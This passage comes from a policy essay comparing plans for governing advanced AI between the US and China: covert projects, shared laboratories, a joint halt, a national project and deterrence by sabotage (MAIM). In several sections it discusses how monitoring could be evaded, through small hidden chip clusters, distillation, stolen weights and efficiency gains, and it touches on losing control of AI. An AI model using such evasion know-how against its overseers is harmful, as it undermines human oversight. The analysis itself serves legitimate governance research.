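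Another reader offers a less demanding standard for the plan. The United States would give up some of its lead to gain several years of alignment research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave. By this standard, Plan A only has to keep any covert project slow enough for the research to finish first, even if it cannot deter every one. The arithmetic above suggests that a small hidden stock would probably allow this, while one near the top of the interval might not.

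### Published research and copied models

Total research transparency is a covert project's best source of help, which is one reason Plan A favours adding compute over improving algorithms. The AI Futures Project would also like researchers to focus on algorithms that work well only at large scale, because these would help the licensed projects but be of little use to a small hidden one.

The group lists whether this can work as an open question. Nobody knows precisely how much software progress depends on experiments that need huge amounts of compute. If most of it does, the covert project would struggle to apply published research or make its own discoveries. If good ideas mostly come from small experiments, publishing them would help the covert project far more, and limiting large experiments would do less to slow everyone down.

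A covert project could also ignore the Consortium's bans on dangerous algorithms, and public discussions might even show it which ones looked most powerful.

If the hidden project stole the weights of an expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, it could skip the training and put copies to work on research at once. Plan A relies on guarded data centres to prevent this. The follow-up post says the exact date when countries become confident in their defences does not matter much to the plan, since development could remain paused until then. But countries do eventually have to agree on whether theft is possible, and the post raises the question of how early they could tell.

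A cheat might instead train its own model on the answers of a stronger one that is available to customers, a technique called distillation. The group wants better ways to limit how much capability can pass between models this way. The slowdown calculation leaves out both theft and distillation, so its results are more reliable for the first years of the agreement than for later years, when there are much stronger models to copy.

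### An algorithm that needs far fewer chips

The most serious technical objection is that a new kind of algorithm could make the shortage of chips irrelevant. One reader of the follow-up post assumes that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an H100 can do at least that many. If someone could train and run AI as efficiently as a brain, the branch's 500,000 H100e could support at least half a million human-level minds, possibly running much faster than human speed. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but even if this one were a hundred times too low, the project would still have the equivalent of several thousand researchers.

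A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog expects the change to come from hardware. The reader predicts that analogue devices, which calculate directly with physical processes, will begin to spread between 2030 and 2035 and be millions of times more efficient than present chips. This is speculative, and laboratory results often take much longer to become products than their supporters expect. Still, a register of today's AI chips would not cover such devices, and their makers might not depend on the few factories that inspectors were watching.

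Steady progress in algorithms could have a similar effect more slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the compute required for a violation falls, searching for hidden sites fails before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones does. Suppose a covert project in 2030 needed 500,000 H100e to be dangerous. A 50-fold improvement in algorithms would reduce this to 10,000, about the size of the smallest site that public research shows satellites can find reliably. At the recent rate of 3-fold a year, that improvement would take about three and a half years. If the agreement slowed the rate to 1.5-fold a year, it would take nearly ten, which is roughly as long as Plan A needs.

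Even then, the licensed projects would have far more compute. World compute grows so quickly in the scenario that by 2033 the covert project would have only a few thousandths of one per cent of it. If everyone adopted the new algorithm at the same time, the licensed projects would finish long before the covert one. But the Consortium would have banned an algorithm that powerful because nobody knew how to use it safely. Governments that suspected a covert project was using it would have to choose between keeping the ban, which might let the covert project win, and lifting it, which would restart the race with far more compute than before.

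## Designs for a shared project or a joint halt

Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*, leaves each country with its own AI companies, so each government has to keep looking for the other's hidden projects. Other designs would give rivals less to hide. Most of them put the most advanced work into one shared project, and one stops that work altogether. Two of the designs borrow from existing institutions, CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and Intelsat (the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network).

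| Design | Who builds the AI | Who holds the weights | Shared safety work | Countries that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory like CERN | Scientists from member states | The laboratory | Whatever members agree to share | Can compete unless a treaty stops them |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | One secure laboratory | The laboratory | Only results it has vetted | Cannot buy AI chips |
| Venture like Intelsat | Companies under contract | Founding members, in encrypted parts | One set of rules for the project | Share benefits if they stop frontier training |
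| Open global investment | One or more companies | The companies | Depends on government rules | Can buy shares or build their own AI |
| Compute organisation | Supervised teams at its sites | The organisation | Safety research and defensive technology | Lose access to chips and models |
| Joint halt | Nobody, above a set limit | Current owners keep existing models | International alignment research | Face chip controls, sanctions and possibly force |

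### One laboratory for the world

CERN pools money and scientists from many countries and publishes its results. An AI laboratory could copy the pooling much more easily than the publishing. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out that espionage hardly matters in fundamental physics, whereas an AGI laboratory would have to protect its models from theft while employing people from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. He also doubts that it could keep up with private companies. The laboratory would not stop countries from running their own national projects, so it would also need a ban on competitors.

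In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose combining such a ban with a single laboratory that has the exclusive right to train models above a certain size. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, per training run. Members would make cloud companies block larger runs and would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the proposal and adds that the consortium should help stop illegal projects.

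The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and try to build versions that it could prove safe. It would add capability only after succeeding, and if the proofs failed it would stop and wait. Its first products would be specialised tools for uses such as medical research, and every member would receive them. Safer designs tend to be less capable, so this cautious approach depends on the laboratory having no competitors.

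To prevent leaks, the laboratory would isolate its network, divide researchers into compartments and threaten leakers with prison. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that this can work. The project is a poor precedent because Soviet spies penetrated it.

MAGIC's secrecy would also apply to its member countries. A method that gets the same capability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much stronger, so the laboratory would vet such research before sharing it, even with scientists from those countries. A government that had closed its own programme might then know little about what the laboratory was building. Member countries would own MAGIC jointly, but much of its daily work would resemble that of a secret national project.

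Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a central laboratory could slow safety research, since separate groups would probably try more approaches. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be harder to guard than a single one. They don't address whether governments would agree to the ban.

### A venture with an American majority

Intelsat is evidence that a country in the lead will sometimes share a technology it could have kept to itself. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build a satellite network alone, but brought in partners mainly to gain influence in developing countries during the Cold War.

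The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. The US had 60.1 per cent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the US also needed some European votes for those decisions. The system reached every continent by 1969. The US had promised to renegotiate in return for quick and favourable terms, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent.

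Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts this to AGI. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares. The project would hire one or more companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. AGI would arrive sooner as a result, which MacAskill accepts because a large lead would let the project pause at dangerous moments.

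Members of the project would need permission to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Outsiders who respected the same limit would get access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with outsiders who did not respect the limit.

The obvious danger is that the United States would take over the project once it had AGI. The founders would therefore put half the computing power outside the US and give all their leaders access to kill switches. They would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among themselves, so that unlocking them would require the consent of six of the nine founders.

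The voting rules are a weaker safeguard. The US would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other founders would together own 15 per cent. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10 per cent, and 23 per cent would be for sale. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes, which the founders could just reach if they all agreed. But companies could buy shares without receiving votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the project counted only the other shares, the US would have 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent, of the votes and could pass major decisions alone. MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but his draft treaty omits that condition.

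Renegotiation might also go differently this time. The draft treaty would have to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and by then the United States might need its partners far less than it did in 1969.

Forethought expects that a project of this kind would be less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with its own network, Intersputnik, which stayed small and did little harm. But a rival AGI project might be dangerous even if it were much smaller than the American one.

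### Shares in a company

A treaty organisation takes time to set up, and AGI may arrive first. Bostrom's open global investment model avoids the delay by starting with companies that already exist. One or more companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in them. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

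Bostrom prefers this model mainly because it is close to present arrangements. Investors can already buy shares in several leading AI developers and their suppliers, and governments could add a treaty later. The companies would resist being nationalised or facing a state-funded competitor, but they might welcome this model, and taxpayers would not have to fund it. He also trusts company law more than a new institution, which would face its first real test just as the stakes became very high. Wealthy, influential shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

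He argues that the result would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. His comparison uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. A national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, though taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains somewhat further.

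A company's shares can be widely owned while a few holders control most of the votes. Bostrom illustrates his model with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held shares in the lowest class, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests giving founders top-class shares to persuade companies to list.

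The model does less for safety than for sharing profits. Bostrom leaves the safety rules to governments and takes no position on whether there should be one company or many. The race would continue among many companies, and limiting the field to one would require the United States to suppress the others and persuade foreign governments to do the same. He admits that shares alone would not make America's rivals give up their own projects today. The United States could still refuse to export the AI that Chinese shareholders had helped to pay for, and dividends would do little to reassure a government that feared American military dominance.

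Foreign investors also might not know what the company was doing. Stock market rules normally require companies to disclose a good deal, and Bostrom expects AI developers to dislike this because it helps competitors. He suggests, among other options, listing in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where requirements are lighter. A company could satisfy his model and still keep its strongest system secret from the public and most of its owners.

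### Shared chips and shared off-switches

In another design, an international organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few secure sites, supervise the development of advanced AI there and forbid development above a certain threshold elsewhere. Members would run the finished models for approved purposes, on chips that the organisation tracked. So that it could start quickly, the organisation would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created after the Second World War to manage their coal and steel industries together.

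Such an organisation would be extremely powerful, so its members would keep ways to stop it. About 30 per cent of them, acting together, could switch off the chips remotely. The sites would also be far from cities, so a country with suitable weapons could destroy them as a last resort without killing many people.

If any six of an organisation's 20 members could trigger the off-switch, they could stop work they considered dangerous, but they could also stop it to win a trade dispute. Requiring more than half the members to agree would make such blackmail harder, but would leave a worried minority with no peaceful way to intervene. Only the stronger military powers could then act alone, so smaller members would have handed over their chips and received little protection. The leading country would give up the most, since its advantage in compute would pass to the organisation at the start.

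### A halt until superintelligence is safe

Scher and colleagues reject a shared project for now because nobody knows how to align superintelligence, whoever builds it. Their November 2025 draft agreement for MIRI would forbid developing superintelligence, potentially for decades. The halt could end once alignment researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as misuse. Development might then resume in a single project under global monitoring.

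The draft sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods from an approved list.

The highest limit is below what some developers had already used by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models, and the agreement could make exceptions for safe applications such as self-driving cars.

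Cheating on a small scale would be slow. At the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations a second for each H100-equivalent, the largest unmonitored cluster, which has 16 H100-equivalents, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

That would change if researchers kept finding better algorithms. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, after ten years. The same small cluster could train it in 18 minutes. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computation.

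The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading a training run over scattered computers, and on better AI chips. An international body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. These limits on research are the sharpest difference from Plan A, which would make the same kind of knowledge public. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, and checking compliance with them would be much harder than counting chips.

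Almost every country would have to take part in the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members would stop selling AI chips to outsiders. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters.

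Since neither government was ready for this in 2025, the draft includes a possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and announce large training runs in advance.
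3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to monitor chips.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on alignment and the other problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence.
6. They build it.

The slow start conflicts with the case for acting early. The draft mainly controls training, on the reasoning that using the AI of August 2025 would not obviously speed up AI research much. If METR's guess is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a halt that begins now would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues warn would need more intrusive monitoring. Each year spent on the first three stages makes this problem worse.

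They acknowledge that a halt has drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of better AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose sensitive information, and governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers. On the risk of abuse, they reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify accepting the other drawbacks. Readers who put the risk much lower, or who think a few years would be enough to solve alignment, have less reason to accept a halt of this length.

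### The Baruch Plan

Governments have discussed a shared monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect all other atomic work. Only the authority could do research on atomic weapons, an exclusive right similar to MAGIC's. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could veto the punishment of a violation.

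The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs and judged when the controls were good enough. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. Soviet leaders also expected America and its friends to dominate the new authority, and they refused to give up the veto that protected them in the Security Council.

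The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. Better terms might not have saved it, because Stalin already had a bomb programme that was using stolen American research. The first Soviet test followed in 1949.

China would have much the same objections to an American-led AGI venture. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would have a majority from the start and its allies would write the rules, while China would have to stop its own frontier training to receive any benefits. Bostrom's model requires less of China but also provides it with little security.

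The MIRI draft avoids more of the Soviet complaints. Both countries would stop at the same time, and each would have a veto on the council that runs the agreement. But inspecting a suspicious site would require the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block a search of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and decide whether to accept the risk or use force. Baruch wanted to deny violators this protection, but the Soviet Union would not join without a veto.

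The comparison has limits. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb, so a freeze would have left it permanently behind in knowledge. China already has advanced AI and could stop from a much stronger position. But AI may be harder to control. The authority could have controlled atomic weapons largely through uranium and a few huge plants, whereas private companies hold most of today's AI knowledge, and thousands of people could take it to a new employer.

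Beliefs about the technology matter even more. Stalin had good reason to think a Soviet bomb would make his country safer, whereas Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders. If both governments believed that, neither would expect to gain much by cheating, and the veto would matter less. If only one did, the other would have roughly the same reasons to refuse as Stalin had.

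A government that proposes a halt also has to appear sincere. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks on Baruch's plan. The limits on training in the MIRI draft would take effect only at the fourth stage, so American and Chinese companies could keep building stronger models throughout the negotiations.

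## Secret national projects and deterrence by sabotage

A shared project or a joint halt needs a rival who will negotiate in good faith. Supporters of an American national project doubt that China would do so and think it is already racing to build AGI, much as Stalin was building a bomb while diplomats discussed the Baruch Plan. They want the United States to reach AGI first, with far better security than AI companies have today. Other strategists agree that the two countries are rivals but expect each to sabotage the other before either could win.

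### The case for an American project

The most official version of the idea is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress. The commission asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it says would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It suggests long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project priority for supplies, neither of which requires secrecy.

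The commission's reason is that a country with a first-mover advantage in key technologies will tip the balance of power. It also notes that China has run such programmes before, including Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964. But in its key findings, the commission puts the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total compute. In these findings it describes government-led and "ostensibly private" Chinese efforts to build advanced models, but does not mention a programme to reach AGI.

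*America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Gladstone AI spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces veterans and AI researchers. The report argues that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." American agencies cannot legally spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government does. Some of the security specialists thought the most likely outcome was that China would wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, then steal its model, sabotage its data centres and finish the work itself.

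After visiting a large data centre, the veterans described a sabotage attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. The project would then have to stop or move its work to a less secure site, where theft would be easier.

Gladstone therefore wants a new data centre far from cities, with vetted staff and as few Chinese parts as possible. The servers would be well away from the walls so that nobody outside could read their electromagnetic signals. Teams studying existing sites had provisionally concluded that they could not be upgraded.

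Everyone Gladstone consulted agreed that the project's energy use would reveal its existence, so China would know from the start and try to disrupt it. Gladstone proposes attacking first, with operations that delay Chinese AI, though its report redacts most of the details. The United States would then secure its own research before speeding it up, because otherwise faster American progress might help China just as much.

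The proposed oversight is modeled on the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would all have to approve major decisions, such as a dangerous training run. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, since some companies filter what the government hears. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to use it alone. The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, while AI companies did most of the technical work.

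The alignment researchers Gladstone interviewed typically put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at between 10 and 80 per cent, and Gladstone wants the United States to keep the option of not building it. But its plan leaves open how elected representatives would hold the project's leaders to account. Security measures would keep the group in charge small and limit what outsiders could learn, so the plan does not answer Kokotajlo's objection that a closed group would be checking its own work.

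### How large a project could be, and how to make it safer

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate what a national project could do if the government pooled private compute. They assume spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which at their peaks took about 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of American GDP. That would now be roughly $122 billion or $244 billion a year.

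They calculate that by the end of 2027 the project could have 27 million H100e, nearly twice the world total that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. It could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Much of this would come from putting the country's compute under one organisation, which would give the largest project four to five times more than it would otherwise have.

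The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho expect chips to run short before power does. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and engineers would need time for smaller trial runs before the full one. Berg and Ho do not say how secret the project would be, but satellites can reliably spot data centres as small as 10 megawatts, and a single site housing all the chips would draw 740 times that.

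More compute would not make the result controllable. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but proposes seven ways to make one less dangerous:

- Technical staff report risks at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute and whenever a model shows a listed capability.
- Staff and leaders can both trigger an emergency pause, and work continues past each checkpoint only if there is a good safety case.
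- A board of technical experts has legal power from Congress to block new training runs.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
- A geopolitics division follows rival projects and prepares for crises, including theft of the weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- Engineers develop ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board sets limits on how much authority AI systems have over research.

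CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used for urgent warnings since 1959, is a useful precedent for the reporting rules. In its first year, it cut the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But fast reporting helps only if someone is willing to act, as the divided committee in *AI 2027* illustrates. A board of independent experts would have less to lose from a pause than that committee's executives and officials, though it would still face the argument that China was close behind.

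Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to plan for diplomacy from the beginning, and to give up racing if alignment looks too difficult. Gladstone would also fund verification technology, but alongside a campaign against China's AI projects. That campaign would give Chinese leaders good reason to see an American offer to inspect their data centres as another attempt to find targets.

### Deterrence by sabotage

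*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a national bid for superintelligence would fail because rivals would not wait for it to succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI because they considered losing the race worse.

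A country with the only superintelligence might be able to invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and a promise not to use them would not reassure those rivals. Their governments would fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten their countries' survival. That fear gives them a strong reason to stop the leader's project while they still can.

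A country trying to stop a rival's AI project would probably start with spying, then try covert sabotage. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the project and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each country knows that its rivals would wreck an attempt at dominance, so it has less reason to make one.

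Despite the name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens. A game model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why punishment would come too late in an AGI race. Leaving aside the up-front cost, striking first with nuclear weapons makes sense only if the prize, *V*, is large enough:

*V* > (1 − *π*)*D* ÷ *π*

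Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. When *π* is 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth more than nine times the damage. The model assumes that a country that controls AGI would dominate everyone else completely, so the loser could not retaliate and this restraint would disappear.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer this kind of objection by arguing that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the project succeeds. It can also deter a country that never finds out who was responsible, since the country only needs to know that its project is likely to fail.

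### What each side must be able to see

A country has to recognise a dangerous project early enough to stop it. The main warning sign Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most forecasts, and that countries could agree on an earlier warning sign if necessary.

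Besides the problem of speed, a government would need spies or inspectors to find out whether people or AIs were directing the research inside a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to check where chips are and let AI systems help inspect data centres. They say the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Those forms start to resemble the cooperative route, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking the rules.

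The country being watched must also know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is acceptable. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out how destructive it would have to be. But an attack on the power grid is easy to recognise, whereas a company may move gradually from using AI as a research assistant to letting it run the research.

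Finally, MAIM requires both countries to remain vulnerable, which is where it conflicts most directly with Gladstone's plan. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation, while Gladstone wants a site that can withstand the best attackers in the world. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a site as an attempt to escape deterrence. The United States also has ordinary reasons to protect its companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that steal or sabotage American AI, and calls the lack of such a strategy a "significant gap." If Washington made that threat without exceptions, it would be trying to deter the same attacks that MAIM relies on.

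Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that sabotage would deter a determined country at all. They argue that a country loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats could still push the country towards safer methods, force it to spend money on protection and expose its intentions. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to gain time, but in making it they concede that some countries might keep going. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until countries can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

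In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually leave rivals fewer large data centres to attack. If AI made computer networks very hard to attack, missiles might be the only remaining threat. A government could then bomb a building because it mistakenly believed a rival was training a dangerous model there. Deterrence would also fail against a leader who did not understand that an AI project might provoke an attack.

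Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that poor information would make any race dangerous. But plans to attack data centres could also make governments quicker to use force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether MAIM or an uncontrolled race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

### The case against racing

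Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing to build AGI is a mistake, even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They think so despite accepting much of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI may come soon and give its owner a decisive advantage.

Their most practical argument is that if a race makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Competition also makes safety tests less useful, because a test that finds a problem helps only if the developer is able to stop. Even if alignment were solved, a rival might still start a preventive war, a small group might misuse AGI to seize power, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they lost control. Laws and diplomacy have to deal with these dangers, and can't speed up as easily as software development.

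They also question whether a small lead would be enough for dominance. The winner might need AI many generations ahead of its rivals', and theft would make such a lead hard to keep. Runaway improvement in AI could create that lead quickly, but would also make it more likely that no government controlled the result.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) groups the dangers into three: the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI. Two of these researchers also wrote the earlier paper, so the new one is not independent support, but it gives more detail on how a war might begin.

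AI capabilities are harder to measure than missiles and aircraft, so two governments could both believe they were stronger and refuse to back down. They might also give AI a role in nuclear decisions to save time in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive attack is inevitable, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and partly because both countries have nuclear weapons. An attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. The early detection that MAIM depends on could therefore lead to war as well as help prevent it.

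Supporters of racing make a serious case that it could help with safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay helped popularise the idea of a national project, argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to work on alignment, an option it would not have if it were behind. Supporters can also point out that researchers need advanced models to study, and may need to use them to align stronger ones.

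The first argument depends on the leader choosing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced its aim of global AI dominance and shown little concern for alignment. They also ask how the United States would get China to accept its safety rules without a war. The second argument is a reason to keep building better models, but not to build them as fast as possible.

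Supporters might still say that if China will race anyway, holding back would only let it win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that China would race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely.

### Whether China is racing

In 2025, Gladstone thought China might be making superintelligence a national priority. It cited a one-trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure, worth about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. The AI company DeepSeek had reportedly taken some employees' passports because they knew trade secrets or possibly state secrets. Local officials had told recruiters to leave DeepSeek's staff alone, and investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee.

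This shows that the authorities value DeepSeek and want to protect it, but it is weaker evidence of a plan to reach AGI first. A government might guard any leading technology company this closely, and China would need new data centres even if it only wanted to spread ordinary AI through its economy.

Some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI. In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees about a new AGI research programme called "Touch High", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has also discussed self-improving AI. His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but have not embraced the idea of superintelligence.

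The Chinese government's main interests seem to lie elsewhere. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on getting AI into every level of the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese development to both Beijing's policies and constraints on the industry. The constraints matter because a country short of chips might concentrate on applications for now and join a race later.

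Chinese companies also release some of their best models for free. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, celebrates the release of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. A government trying to keep a decisive technology from its rivals probably wouldn't applaud such a release, though it might still restrict a much stronger model.

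Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They add that the US government has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China.

Official Chinese thinking may be changing. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slower development. Leaders who take the idea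 seriously could become more cautious or decide that they must not let the United States get there first.

China could also have a secret state project, and public statements cannot rule that out. But Gladstone's point about energy applies to China too. A project small enough to hide would have so little compute that it would be far behind unless it could steal American models.

The public evidence therefore gives little support to the commission's call for a race. It is less of a problem for Gladstone's case for better security, because China could steal a model even if it were not trying to build AGI itself. MAIM does not require a Chinese AGI project either, because China would have a reason to sabotage an American project as soon as its leaders believed the project might succeed.

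## What governments and companies began in 2026

The American and Chinese governments started a dialogue about AI while strategists argued about whether China was racing. By early December 2026 the two governments had also promised an emergency channel and, according to the United States, reached an understanding on military AI. They had not agreed to any limits on development or any inspections. Some leaders and employees of American AI companies asked for rules that would slow the whole field.

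### From Beijing to Washington

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced there that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

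Chinese commentators explained the talks the opposite way. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared China was gaining the advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Each side could therefore tell its public that its own strength had led to the talks. This matters for Plan A because Scott Alexander expects China to sign mainly out of fear of losing. Governments evidently don't need to agree on who is ahead before they talk, though they might need to before they accept inspections.

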